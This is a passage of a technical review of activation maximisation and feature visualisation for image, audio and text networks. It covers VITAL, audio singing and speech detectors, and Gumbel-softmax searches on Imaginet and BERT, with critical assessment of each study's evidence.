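These experiments date from 2016, and their target networks and generators are now old. The usual generators today are diffusion models, which draw an image by gradually removing noise from a random start. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a search that uses Stable Diffusion, which draws images from text descriptions. The generator and the target network stay fixed, and the gradient passes through both to a soft prompt, a set of adjustable numbers that stands in for words. The search maximises a hidden neuron's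 activation or the logarithm of a class's probability. It has the same structure as DGN-AM but searches over descriptions instead of fc6 features.

Zhou and colleagues object that information is lost between image and prompt, which can make the method ineffective for units inside the network. This is plausible, because words describe a class like "bell pepper" better than the particular curve or texture that such a unit might respond to.

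### Matching real images instead

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, avoid trained generators because it is hard to tell what the generator contributes to an image from what the target network contributes. They return to changing pixels directly. VITAL looks for an image that produces the same distribution of activations inside the network as a set of real reference images, rather than one that maximises the activation. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of it. For a hidden neuron, they are the small crops of training images that activate it most.

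The matching works one channel at a time. Suppose a channel responds to the synthetic image with activations of 5, 0, 3 and 1 at four positions. The computer sorts the channel's activations for each reference image and averages them across the images at each rank, which might give 4, 1, 0 and 0. Each synthetic activation gets the reference value of the same rank as its goal, so the goals for the four positions are 4, 0, 1 and 0. The loss is the average squared difference, here (1 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 1.5, and the search changes the pixels to reduce its sum over channels and several layers. The loss doesn't depend on where in the image the activations occur. If the synthetic image repeats a pattern all over, the channel has too many high activations and the loss rises, whereas maximisation would reward the repetition.

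Plain matching would also reproduce whatever accompanies the feature that a neuron detects, such as the grass behind a bird's beak. For hidden neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. Layer-wise relevance propagation calculates this score by working backwards from the target to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed. Görgün and colleagues also tried this for whole classes, and the image for "agaric", a mushroom, then showed only the cap and its colouring, not the stem. They consider this closer to what the network uses but harder for people to understand, and they leave the scores out of their main class images. Those images are easier to recognise partly because they include things the network may not rely on.

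The table compares VITAL with three other methods that have no trained generator. The Fourier method, from *Feature Visualization*, adjusts the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. MACO keeps each wave at the strength it has in a typical photograph and changes only its position. DeepInversion maximises a class's score while matching simple statistics of features from real images. For each method, the table gives the percentage of images that the target network assigned to the intended class, followed by the percentage for CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text.

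| Images | ResNet50 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – / 69.1 | – / 64.8 | – / 65.8 |
| VITAL | 99.9 / 66.6 | 99.8 / 68.2 | 89.6 / 56.0 |
| DeepInversion | 100 / 29.9 | – | – |
| MACO | 29.4 / 12.9 | 44.3 / 3.9 | 24.9 / 17.5 |
| Fourier | 21.3 / 6.7 | 25.3 / 1.7 | 17.0 / 10.3 |

CLIP's accuracy is more informative than the target network's, because the target network classifies DeepInversion's images correctly every time, while CLIP does so less than a third of the time. VITAL comes close to real photographs on ResNet50, but its search starts with 50 photographs of the right class, which already supply information about that class. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.3%, while ResNet50's stayed at 99.9%. The image's content depends heavily on the reference photographs, and the target network's accuracy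 doesn't show when they are wrong.

For 90 hidden neurons of ResNet50, the activation from synthetic images was compared with that from the 50 real images that excite each neuron most. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a synthetic image activates the neuron more than a real one does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL doesn't try to maximise the activation, yet its images did about as well as the real ones. The Fourier method and MACO do try, and their images usually fell short. Their hand-designed priors may be part of the reason, as with blurring in the 2014 experiments.

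People also preferred VITAL's images. In a study with 58 participants, VITAL got roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 as the other methods, both for fitting a class name and for resembling a hidden neuron's reference crops. The second task favours VITAL, since it builds its images to match such crops. When participants described a class image without knowing the class, their descriptions were also closest to the true class for VITAL. In a second study, 42 other people took a test modelled on *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* For nine hidden neurons, they answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. Both studies compared synthetic images only with each other. In the earlier research, real photographs had helped people at least as much as synthetic images, so it remains open whether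 people learn more from a VITAL image than from the reference images used to build it.

Because VITAL depends on references, it is partly a dataset search and can likewise miss inputs outside the collection. The references also helped with one channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. Görgün and colleagues grouped the reference crops by similarity and synthesised a separate image for each group, where MACO had given one confusing mixture. VITAL still has trouble with complicated scenes, such as those with an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner. Synthesising an image takes about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for a hidden neuron.

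### Vision transformers

The two ViT networks in the table are vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Every layer updates each patch's list using information from all the other patches, so the network has no small detector that slides across the image. The objective and the gradient stay the same, but researchers have to decide what counts as a channel.

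Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, take one position in these lists and combine its values across all patches. They use the Fourier method with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and run 1,000 steps per image. They present visualising intermediate layers as an extension of earlier work. This is hardly new for convolutional networks, since DGN-AM already covered all eight layers of CaffeNet, but few studies had done it for transformers. In ViT-B/16, they found fine textures such as dots and stripes in the first two layers, and more complex patterns that spread over the whole image by layer 5. Maximising the logits for "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" produced recognisable colours and textures, but the outlines were vaguer than those from three convolutional networks.

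They suggest that larger models form more abstract features. Their comparison can't show this, because ViT-B/16 is both the only transformer and, with 86 million weights, more than three times the size of the next largest network. The results are also only images, with no measurements or tests on people. The vagueness may come from the search as much as from the network. Zhu and Cangelosi report that optimisation gets harder as transformers grow, and they propose using learned priors or diffusion models to help. VITAL's figures support this explanation. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 3.9% of MACO's images and 68.2% of VITAL's, so a transformer can yield clear class images when real photographs guide the search. On ViT-L-32, a few classes, such as "scorpion" and "water snake", remained unclear even with VITAL.

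Many researchers who study transformers use dataset search instead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes showing the images that activate a feature most strongly as a common way to interpret it. This was not enough for SAE features in early layers, because such a feature often responds to a single patch and the rest of the image is irrelevant. The paper therefore shows only the patches that activate the feature most, a practice borrowed from work on language models, where researchers look at individual tokens.

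## Does the same procedure work on audio networks?

Many audio networks take a mel spectrogram as input, a grid of numbers like an image, so the same gradient ascent formulas apply to them. It is less certain that the results will be recognisable to a person. Mishra and colleagues tested this using a trained generator, on a network for which they already knew the correct answer.

### A singing detector and a generator of pop music

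The target network is an eight-layer convolutional network that Jan Schlüter and Thomas Grill designed in 2015. It takes 1.6 seconds of music and computes the probability that someone is singing at the centre of the excerpt. Mishra and colleagues trained their own copy on 61 of the 93 French pop songs in the Jamendo dataset, where annotators had marked each vocal passage. Its error rate on the test songs was 8.4%, compared with 8.2% for the original.

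Mishra and colleagues cut pop songs from another collection, FMA, into excerpts of the same length and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on them. Like DGN-AM's training, this pairs a generator with a discriminator. The code z consists of 128 values, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Unlike DGN-AM's generator, which had learned to invert a particular classifier's activations, this one was trained without the singing detector and without labels showing which excerpts contained singing.

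The search looks for

z* = argmax [ a(G(z)) + λ log p(z) ],

where p(z) is the density of the normal distribution. For that distribution, log p(z) equals −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so the second term is a penalty on the squared length of the code. DGN-AM's penalty also corresponds to a Gaussian, but there the Gaussian was only a rough guess about what codes look like. Here it is the distribution that supplied the generator's codes during training.

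The second term should ideally be the log-probability of the spectrogram, but nobody can compute that. Mishra and colleagues assume that a well-trained generator makes the term they use roughly proportional to it. This need not be true, because a generator can turn a large region of codes into almost the same spectrogram and a small region into very different ones. In practice the assumption probably mattered little. A random code of 128 values has a squared length of about 128, so with their final λ of 0.001 the penalty is about 0.06, while the search raised the activation by 4.5 to 6.5 in their published examples. The results must have stayed realistic mainly because of the generator itself and the small number of steps.

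The detector has a single output unit, and a sigmoid function converts its raw value a into the probability s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The derivative of s explains why maximising the probability stalled the search:

∂s/∂x = s(1 − s) · ∂a/∂x.

When a, the value before the sigmoid, is 6, the factor s(1 − s) in the gradient of the sigmoid output s is about 0.0025. Taking the logarithm, which solves a similar problem in image classifiers, wouldn't help, because the gradient of log s is (1 − s) · ∂a/∂x, which still vanishes as s approaches 1. Mishra and colleagues switched to maximising a. This has no drawback in a network with only one output, since there are no other classes to suppress.

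### Choosing the settings with a distance

Nguyen and colleagues had chosen DGN-AM's settings by looking at the images. Mishra and colleagues considered this too slow and too subjective, and replaced it with a number. For each combination of settings, they generate 50 examples and record how strongly each one activates the target. They also run the training songs through the detector and keep the 50 excerpts with the highest activations. The distance between the two sets is

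D = (μᵣ − μ_g)² + vᵣ + v_g − 2√(vᵣv_g),

where μᵣ and vᵣ are the mean and variance of the activations for real excerpts, and μ_g and v_g are those for generated ones. This is a one-dimensional version of the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of how closely an image generator's output resembles real photographs. The last three terms are the square of √vᵣ − √v_g, so D is just the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real excerpts had a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones had a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3, D would be 1 + 4 = 5.

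D rises when the activations are too high as well as when they are too low. Mishra and colleagues want this because fooling inputs often excite a unit far more than any real recording does. D also rises if the activations vary too little, which can happen when every search ends at the same example. Each search still maximises activation, but selecting settings this way changes the aim of the method, because the researcher keeps the settings that produce examples which excite the target about as much as the best real recordings do.

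They tried step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the same three values for λ, and 100, 500 or 1,000 steps, which makes 27 combinations. The best, median and worst were:

| Rank | Step size | λ | Steps | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.654 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 500 | 35.880 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1557.733 |

The best combination changed the generator's initial spectrogram only slightly. The median one added a somewhat unrealistic amount of harmonic and high-frequency energy. The worst concentrated the energy in a few places and raised the activation to as much as 78. The search used Adam, an optimiser that changes each value by at most roughly the step size on each update. In the best combination, each value in the code could therefore move by about 1 in total, or one standard deviation of the distribution the generator was trained on. In the worst, it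 could move by about 100, far outside that distribution.

D uses only one number per example, so a meaningless spectrogram with the right activation would score as well as a sung phrase. Mishra and colleagues compared D with their own judgement of the spectrograms for these three combinations and two starting codes, and left tests with listeners for later. D also requires a dataset search to find the 50 best real excerpts.

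### What the detector responded to

With the best settings, Mishra and colleagues searched upwards and downwards from the same four codes. These are the target's activations, before the sigmoid:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | −0.5 | −0.94 | 1.55 | −3.47 |
| After maximising | 5.83 | 5.52 | 6.1 | 2.96 |
| After minimising | −6.23 | −7.21 | −6.45 | −6.36 |

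The detector initially gave the four examples probabilities of singing between 3% and 82%. Maximising raised all four to 95% or more, and minimising lowered them to below 0.2%.

The maximised spectrograms contained more harmonic sound, which appears as stacked horizontal lines. They had little energy in the lowest frequencies, below the range of the voice, and few abrupt sounds such as drum hits. The minimised ones had more bass and stronger drum hits. Each pair came from the same generator and the same starting code, so any difference between them must come from the detector. A maximised example alone would be weaker evidence, because it would contain whatever the generator tends to produce. Singers in pop music usually have bass and drums behind them, so the scarcity of these sounds in the maximised spectrograms suggests that the detector treats them as evidence against singing, though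 four pairs are too few to settle it.

Mishra and colleagues report that "initial listening tests" of the reconstructed audio agreed with what they saw. They don't give the number of listeners, the procedure or the scores, and they describe a larger test as future work. They chose a target whose meaning they knew so that they could check the answer. They could have applied the same objective to a hidden neuron but didn't, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can reveal something nobody already knew.

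### Spoken words

*Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2019) applies activation maximisation to a convolutional classifier trained on Speech Commands, a collection of 105,829 recordings of 35 short spoken words such as "left", "two" and "off". The classifier labelled 82.75% of the test recordings correctly. For the prior, Soomro and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the same collection and used its decoder, which turns a short code back into a spectrogram, as the generator. They searched over the decoder's input codes and, for comparison, searched directly over spectrograms without a prior.

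The search started from 10,000 random inputs for each word. A second classifier, which had the same design and training but was not used in the search, then classified the results.

| Search | Target classifier chose the intended word | Second classifier chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Without a prior | 96.8% | 7.6% |
| Through the decoder | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Guessing among 35 words would give about 3%. Without a prior, then, the search mostly found patterns that worked on one network, much like the fooling images of 2014. With the decoder, most results carried over to the second network, and the search also reached higher activations. But searches for "up", "tree" and "go" tended to produce something that the second classifier classified as a different word. Even where the two classifiers agreed, a person might not hear the word, because both were trained on the same recordings and could make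 the same mistakes.

Soomro and colleagues turned a sample of the spectrograms into sound and asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate their clarity from 1 (completely unclear speech) to 5. A rating of 2 or more meant that some speech was audible. Among the samples that had started as noise, 23 of the 35 words averaged above 1.5 with the decoder, but only one did without it. The decoder clearly helped, but 1.5 is a low threshold, and real recordings scored nearly 4 after the same conversion to sound. The raters also saw the intended word while they listened, so their scores don't show whether they would have recognised it from the sound alone.

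When the search started from real recordings, the decoder made the results worse, lowering the average rating from 3.58 to 2.97. Soomro and colleagues blame the autoencoder, which smooths every spectrogram it processes. A learned prior of this quality improves noise but damages speech that was already clear.

Soomro and colleagues also tried to find out why the classifier made mistakes. They encoded test recordings, searched for codes that activated the correct word more strongly, and plotted how the codes moved. Codes for the same word moved in the same direction regardless of who spoke it. They take this as a strong indication that differences between speakers caused many of the errors. This is weak evidence, because a search that pushes every example towards the same word would probably move the codes in a similar direction whatever caused the errors. They don't report how many errors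 this would explain.

### Searches without a trained generator

Earlier work on audio used simpler priors. Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, studied a network that transcribes speech letter by letter from a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands. Each letter depends on a window of 206 time steps. They started from a random input of that size and ran 250 steps of gradient ascent with two penalties, one on the absolute values in the spectrogram and one on their squares. They targeted neurons that respond strongly when the network recognises the letter "a".

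Krug and Stober could interpret the results for the first two layers. One neuron responded to energy shifting towards higher frequencies, and another to changes in energy mostly at lower frequencies. In the eighth layer and the output layer, the results no longer looked like spectrograms, and the researchers could find no pattern in them. They conclude that the network hadn't learned a single abstract representation of each letter, which would make sense because English letters sound different in different words.

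The experiment can't support that conclusion. Both penalties apply to each value separately, as the intensity penalty does to each pixel, so they don't favour speech over static. Searching an image classifier without an effective prior also produces static, even when the classifier recognises the object well. Krug and Stober acknowledge that a stronger prior, such as a GAN, would give more natural results, but warn that it would favour resemblance to the data over insight into the network.

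The optimised input for the output neuron was zero at the beginning and end of its window, which can be seen without recognising anything in the input. The penalties push a value to zero unless changing it increases the activation, so these parts probably had little influence on the neuron. Krug and Stober infer that the network doesn't use its full capacity and could be smaller.

Krug and Stober got clearer results by averaging real speech. For each letter, they collected the spectrogram windows in which the network had recognised it and aligned them at the moment to which the prediction was most sensitive. They then averaged the windows and subtracted the average for all letters. The result for "a" showed two bands of energy, at about 700 and 2,700 Hz. These are formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish vowels. The result for "t" showed a short burst across all frequencies.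 These patterns show what the recordings had in common, and Krug and Stober point out that the network may not use all of them.

Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, shows inputs optimised for a speech recogniser, using a penalty on high-frequency detail. The inputs for early layers look like fragments of spectrograms, and those for deep layers look highly unnatural, as in 2018. The rest of the thesis instead compares how the network responds to groups of recordings. To judge those comparisons, a person only has to know that a spoken "a" is more like an "e" than like a "t".

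Activation maximisation without a trained generator gave more varied results for TL-IMINET, a network that finds a recording from someone's vocal imitation of it. *Sound Search by Text Description or Vocal Imitation?* (2019) mentions that TL-IMINET's developers used the method to see and hear what the network had learned. TL-IMINET takes an imitation and a recording and estimates how well they match. Each input has its own convolutional layers, and later layers combine the two.

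The developers had to modify the trained network slightly before running the search. A ReLU unit has zero gradient for negative inputs, so a search that starts there can't make progress. They replaced each ReLU with a "leaky" version that lets through 30% of a negative value. In the first layer, they found simple edges that sounded like low humming. In the second, they found textures, and in the third, patterns that resembled real spectrograms. Some third-layer results on the imitation side sounded to them like birdsong and flowing water.

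A neuron in the combined layers responds to an imitation and a recording together, so the search has to adjust both. The two sounds in each resulting pair changed over time in similar ways but differed in tone. The method extends easily to pairs because the gradient covers both inputs at once. But all the descriptions of these sounds come from the developers, and a neuron whose best input resembles flowing water does not necessarily detect water.

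### Time and frequency are different axes

Some techniques that work for photographs rely on properties that spectrograms don't have. A bell pepper is still a bell pepper if it moves a few pixels in any direction. If a spoken "a" moves along the time axis, the same vowel occurs slightly later, but if it moves along the frequency axis, its formants change and it may become another vowel. Jitter is therefore a reasonable prior for time but a doubtful one for frequency. Rotation is even less suitable, because it would turn a steady tone into one that rises or falls.

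Total variation, a penalty meant to remove static from photographs, also favours hiss over singing. A steady note from a voice with ten harmonics might raise ten separate frequency bands by 1. Along the frequency axis, the value then rises and falls ten times, which adds 20 to the penalty at each time step. If the same ten bands were adjacent, the sound would be a block of noise and would add only 2 per time step. A researcher could reduce this problem by penalising changes over time more than changes over frequency, but that would work against drum hits and consonants like "t", which are brief and cover many frequencies.

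Network designs reflect the same difference. The speech recogniser that Krug and Stober studied slides its detectors along time only and treats the 128 frequency bands as separate channels. The singing detector uses small square detectors, as image networks do, but the GAN's discriminator starts with tall ones that cover 5 time steps and all 80 frequency bands, so it can check the whole spectrum at once.

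### Turning a spectrogram back into sound

Unlike an image, which can be viewed as soon as the search ends, a spectrogram must be converted into a waveform before anyone can hear it, and it lacks some of the information needed. The singing detector's preprocessing cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of 1,024 measurements, each starting 315 measurements after the previous one. For each window, it calculates the strength and phase (the point a wave has reached in its cycle) of 513 frequencies. It then discards the phases and combines the strengths into 80 bands. Converting the result back into sound therefore requires estimating 513 strengths from 80 values, and a phase for each, in every window.

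TL-IMINET's developers used the Griffin–Lim algorithm for the phases. In its usual form, it works as follows:

1. Give each frequency in each window an arbitrary phase.
2. Combine the windows into a single waveform.
3. Calculate the strengths and phases of that waveform.
4. Keep the new phases, restore the intended strengths and return to step 2.

The overlap makes this possible. Each moment of sound falls in about three of the detector's windows, and their phases have to agree or the waves partly cancel out. Each round reduces the disagreement. But an optimised spectrogram may not correspond exactly to any waveform, because a search that changes each value separately can produce combinations that no real sound has. The sound a person hears may then have a different spectrogram from the one that excited the target. A researcher can check how different it is by converting the sound back into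 a spectrogram and running that through the network. Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Soomro and colleagues report doing this.

Soomro and colleagues converted their spectrograms to speech with WaveNet, a vocoder already trained on natural speech. WaveNet was therefore itself a kind of learned prior, and could have made poor spectrograms sound more like speech. The ratings suggest that this effect was limited, because when the search started from noise and didn't use the decoder, the samples for nearly every word still sounded unclear. We can't tell from the ratings whether WaveNet made the better samples sound clearer.

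One could also optimise the waveform directly, which Krug and Stober mention as a possible next step. The gradient can pass through the calculation of the spectrogram, so this would work even for a network that takes spectrograms, and the phase problem would disappear. But 1.6 seconds of music would require 35,280 numbers instead of 9,200, and the prior would have to describe realistic waveforms. Yadav (2021) observes in *Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification* that most interpretation of networks that take waveforms had stopped at the frequency response of the first layer. Yadav instead turns features from the intermediate layers of networks that recognise sound events into sound.

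### Real recordings as the usual method

Real recordings can be played without the generator and vocoder that a synthetic sound may need. In 2021, researchers at the University of Maryland used recordings to make the features of Jasper, a speech-recognition network, audible. For each feature, they found the 20 half-second clips that activated it most and counted which words and phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, occurred in them. They presented this as an audio counterpart to feature visualisation, although they didn't synthesise anything.

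Features in early layers responded to particular phonemes and often to one kind of voice. For many of them, more than 90% of the top clips came from speakers of one sex. This was less common in deeper layers, where longer words tended to produce the strongest responses. To reduce the influence of individual voices, the researchers also ranked words by their average activation across speakers. An ordinary gradient search produces one sound in one voice, so it couldn't easily show whether a feature responds to the phoneme "o" or to low voices.

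Recent work on audio follows the same pattern. Aparin and colleagues interpret the SAE features of Whisper and HuBERT by inspecting the recordings that activate them most, from a reference set of 1,000. They also average the mel spectrograms of the moments when a feature is active, much as Krug and Stober averaged speech, and have a captioning model describe the active sounds. They don't synthesise inputs. For some features, they also test the effect of changing the feature inside the network. Whisper sometimes reports speech in recordings that contain none, so they found the features that predicted these errors and shifted the network's activations away from them. This reduced false detections of speech by 70%, with almost no loss of transcription accuracy. The result shows that these features affect Whisper's output, which neither a top-ranked clip nor an optimised sound can show by itself.

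In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) study 32 hidden neurons in classifiers of musical genres and instruments. They split recordings into three-second clips and give each clip tags such as "slow", "bright" or "melodic", based on whether a measurement falls in the lowest or highest quarter of the training data. For each neuron, they collect the clips that reach at least 60% of its maximum activation and those that stay below 20%. A program then searches for a combination of tags, such as "soft and melodic", that fits the strongly activating clips and excludes the weakly activating ones. They confirm a combination if at least half of the new clips that match it activate the neuron strongly. Several neurons had combinations that passed this test.

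Das and Hitzler's classifiers take 57 measurements of each clip, such as its tempo and average loudness, instead of a spectrogram. Activation maximisation would be easy here, but it would return 57 numbers, and many different sounds could share them. Das and Hitzler say that most methods for explaining audio networks still highlight the parts of an input that influenced a prediction, and that there is much less research on what hidden neurons represent. Their own method again searches through real clips.

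Audio generators have improved greatly since Mishra and colleagues trained their GAN. Diffusion models can now produce realistic music from a text description, and an audio counterpart to DEXTER could use one as its prior. There appears to be no published example of this, though that is hard to confirm. Recent studies of these models have other purposes. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) find that a few consecutive layers control the instruments, vocals and genre, and they adjust those layers to change the music. *Direct Conditioning of Audio Diffusion Transformers on fMRI Reveals Cortical Contributions* (2026) uses Stable Audio, a diffusion model, to reconstruct sounds from brain scans. This required a new pathway into the model, because Stable Audio accepts only text descriptions and a duration. A search like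 DEXTER's could work without a new pathway, since it adjusts the numbers that stand in for the text. It would still have to pass a gradient back through the whole diffusion process, and the results would cover only the sounds that the model can produce.

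## Why does gradient ascent break down on text?

Tokens are discrete, but a language model's embeddings are continuous, so a gradient still exists. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 30,522 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. These embeddings are isolated points, and almost all of the space between them corresponds to no text, so a small step from one token's embedding usually lands on no token.

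### A peak between two tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and a neuron's activation is

a(x) = 1 − 4(x − 0.5)².

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and a neuron's activation at x is 1 − 4(x − 0.5)². Both tokens give an activation of 0. The gradient is −8(x − 0.5), which is 4 at x = 0. With a step size of 0.05, gradient ascent moves from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.32, and the activation rises to 0.64 and then 0.87. Further steps approach x = 0.5, where the activation is 1. But no token has the embedding 0.5, and rounding to 0 or 1 brings the activation back to 0.

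With real embeddings, the search also ends far from any token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, ran gradient ascent on the embeddings of a small language-and-vision model. The results had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Thompson and colleagues note that rounding such a result to the nearest token can leave the target with a low activation.

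The nearest tokens can also be a poor guide to what the optimised embeddings do. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) optimised embeddings to make GPT-2 perform a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They also penalised the embeddings' distance from those of an unrelated text, which could be a description of another task. Across five tasks and 62 texts, average accuracy fell by no more than 2.3% on any task, and on most tasks the nearest tokens matched the unrelated text almost word for word.

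Khashabi and colleagues built these embeddings to mislead, so their experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary search would end at one. The effect was also weaker for very short texts. With four tokens, they couldn't match the text closely without losing accuracy.

### A soft choice that hardens

Another approach is to search over mixtures of tokens. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix M gives the token's embedding. If the vector instead contains a weight p_v for each token v, the model receives Σ p_v m_v, the weighted average of the token embeddings m_v. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to one, and the search can change them gradually.

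This doesn't solve the problem in the example, because x = 0.5 is an equal mixture of the two tokens. The search also needs something that pushes it towards a single token. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, provide this with a temperature τ and random noise:

y_v = exp((log p_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_w exp((log p_w + g_w)/τ),  g_v = −log(−log u_v),

where each u_v is a random number between 0 and 1. The model receives the mixture with weights y_v.

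The temperature controls how evenly the weights are spread. For two tokens with p = (0.6, 0.4) and no noise, the weights are about (0.51, 0.49) at τ = 10, (0.6, 0.4) at τ = 1, and (0.98, 0.02) at τ = 0.1. The noise is distributed so that the second token gets the larger weight exactly 40% of the time. Each step is therefore a softened random draw from p, which lets the search try tokens other than the most probable one.

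Jang and colleagues developed the method for training networks that make discrete choices, not for finding inputs. They report that at a low temperature the draws are closer to real tokens, and almost match them, but the gradient varies much more from one draw to the next than at a high temperature. They usually start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, which is called annealing. When a search for text ends, the researcher keeps the token with the largest weight at each position.

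### Imaginet

Poerner and colleagues applied this method to Imaginet, a model they trained on 566,435 image captions. It consists of two recurrent networks that share word embeddings. One predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes.

They compared four kinds of gradient ascent, which changed the embeddings directly, the token weights without a softmax, the weights with a softmax, and the weights with Gumbel-softmax. The targets were 160 randomly chosen units in the final layers and groups of neurons in the hidden layers, because single hidden neurons were too easy to maximise to show differences between the methods. They then turned each result into real words and compared the activation those words produced with the highest activation from any phrase in a large collection of captions.

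Only Gumbel-softmax beat the dataset search. It did so in the final and hidden layers of both networks, and each of the four differences was highly significant (p < 0.001). These are three of the published examples:

| Target | Best phrase from the captions | Synthesised phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A visual unit | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.44) | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.46) |
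| Next word "umbrella" | "a woman sitting under an" (13.28) | "campbell lawn raincoat under an" (17.54) |
| Next word "race" | "finish line at a horse" (9.45) | "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (13.32) |

The phrases synthesised for the visual network rarely contained function words such as "a" and "in". Captions nearly always contain such words, so a search through captions can't show whether the network's response depends on them. Some phrases synthesised for the next-word network ended with function words that suited the next word, such as "under an" before "umbrella". Poerner and colleagues conclude that the next-word network had learned some syntax and that the visual network ignores function words. The second conclusion is too strong, because function words could affect the visual network and still be displaced by content words that activate it more.

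The phrase for "race" shows that the unit responds to motorbikes as well as horses, which the best caption didn't reveal. But Poerner and colleagues judge a phrase by its activation alone, and in the DGN-AM image experiments, higher activation didn't make a result more recognisable. A reader also can't tell from the total activation whether "fangs" excites the pizza unit or is an accident of the search.

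### BERT

The same technique gave unreliable results on BERT, a much larger model that reads all the tokens of a sentence together. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) took the ten sentences in a large collection that activated the chosen neuron most strongly, and started each search from one of them. They kept the markers at the beginning and end of the sentence fixed and used Gumbel-softmax to change one, several or all of the words in between.

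The search started from a good sentence and could have kept it, so it should never have ended with a lower activation. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish. Other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. Changing only one word worked more often but still failed for some neurons. Bäuerle and Wexler don't give a success rate or the number of neurons they tried, so it is hard to say how common the failures were.

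They looked closely at two failures. In the first, they tested every token in one position and found that "hands" excited the neuron most. The search had given "hands" a very low weight early on, when mixtures of other tokens worked better. As the temperature fell, it could no longer return to "hands" and was left with three word pieces that barely excited the neuron. The two-token example would fail in the same way if it had a third token with an activation of 0.3. The search would move towards the equal mixture of the first two, which gives 1, and annealing would then reduce the mixture to one of them, which gives 0.

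In the second case, the word "for" strongly excited the neuron, but the tokens with the most similar embeddings didn't. None of these neighbours would have been among the thirty best tokens for that position. A gradient describes only what happens close to the current point, so it can't guide a search towards an isolated token from far away.

Bäuerle and Wexler then changed the objective to reproducing the activations of a whole layer. They fed BERT a sentence, saved the layer's activations, and searched for an input that would reproduce them, starting from a random sentence of the same length. This worked better, especially for early layers. In later layers, it replaced some words with related ones, such as "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". They take this as evidence that the method had no major conceptual flaw.

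Thompson and colleagues later described this early work as moderately successful on smaller models and unsuccessful on BERT, and Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, call it a partial success on smaller language models. The early experiments differed in their targets as well as in model size. Many of Poerner and colleagues' targets were output units, including the logits of particular next words, whereas Bäuerle and Wexler targeted individual neurons inside BERT.

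### Dropping the demand for real tokens

One could also accept that the best input isn't text. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) argue that forcing the search to end at real tokens hides what a neuron responds to. Their method, feature textualisation, optimises a single position between BERT's two fixed markers. It adjusts that position's 30,522 token weights without a softmax, so the resulting embedding can lie anywhere in embedding space. They ran 5,000 steps for each of 924 neurons, a random tenth of those in BERT's 12 layers, and used no prior.

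The optimised embeddings gave an average activation of 42.5. Baeumel and colleagues also tried every token in the vocabulary, and the best one for each neuron gave an average of 1.28, about 3% as much. The average cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and its nearest token was 0.124. In the same space, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest token was not the one that activated the neuron most, so rounding the embedding to its nearest token would almost always have picked the wrong one.

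Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT don't encode words. The gap in activation is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Without a prior, a search on an image classifier also ends in static that the network confidently labels a bell pepper, and this isn't taken as evidence that the unit has nothing to do with peppers. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their embeddings may be inputs of this kind. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of roughly 0.15 to the nearest of 30,522 evenly scattered vectors, so the embeddings' similarity of 0.124 is no higher than chance might produce. The embeddings may mainly show how BERT behaves on inputs that no text would produce. The test also used single words, whereas BERT learned from sentences.

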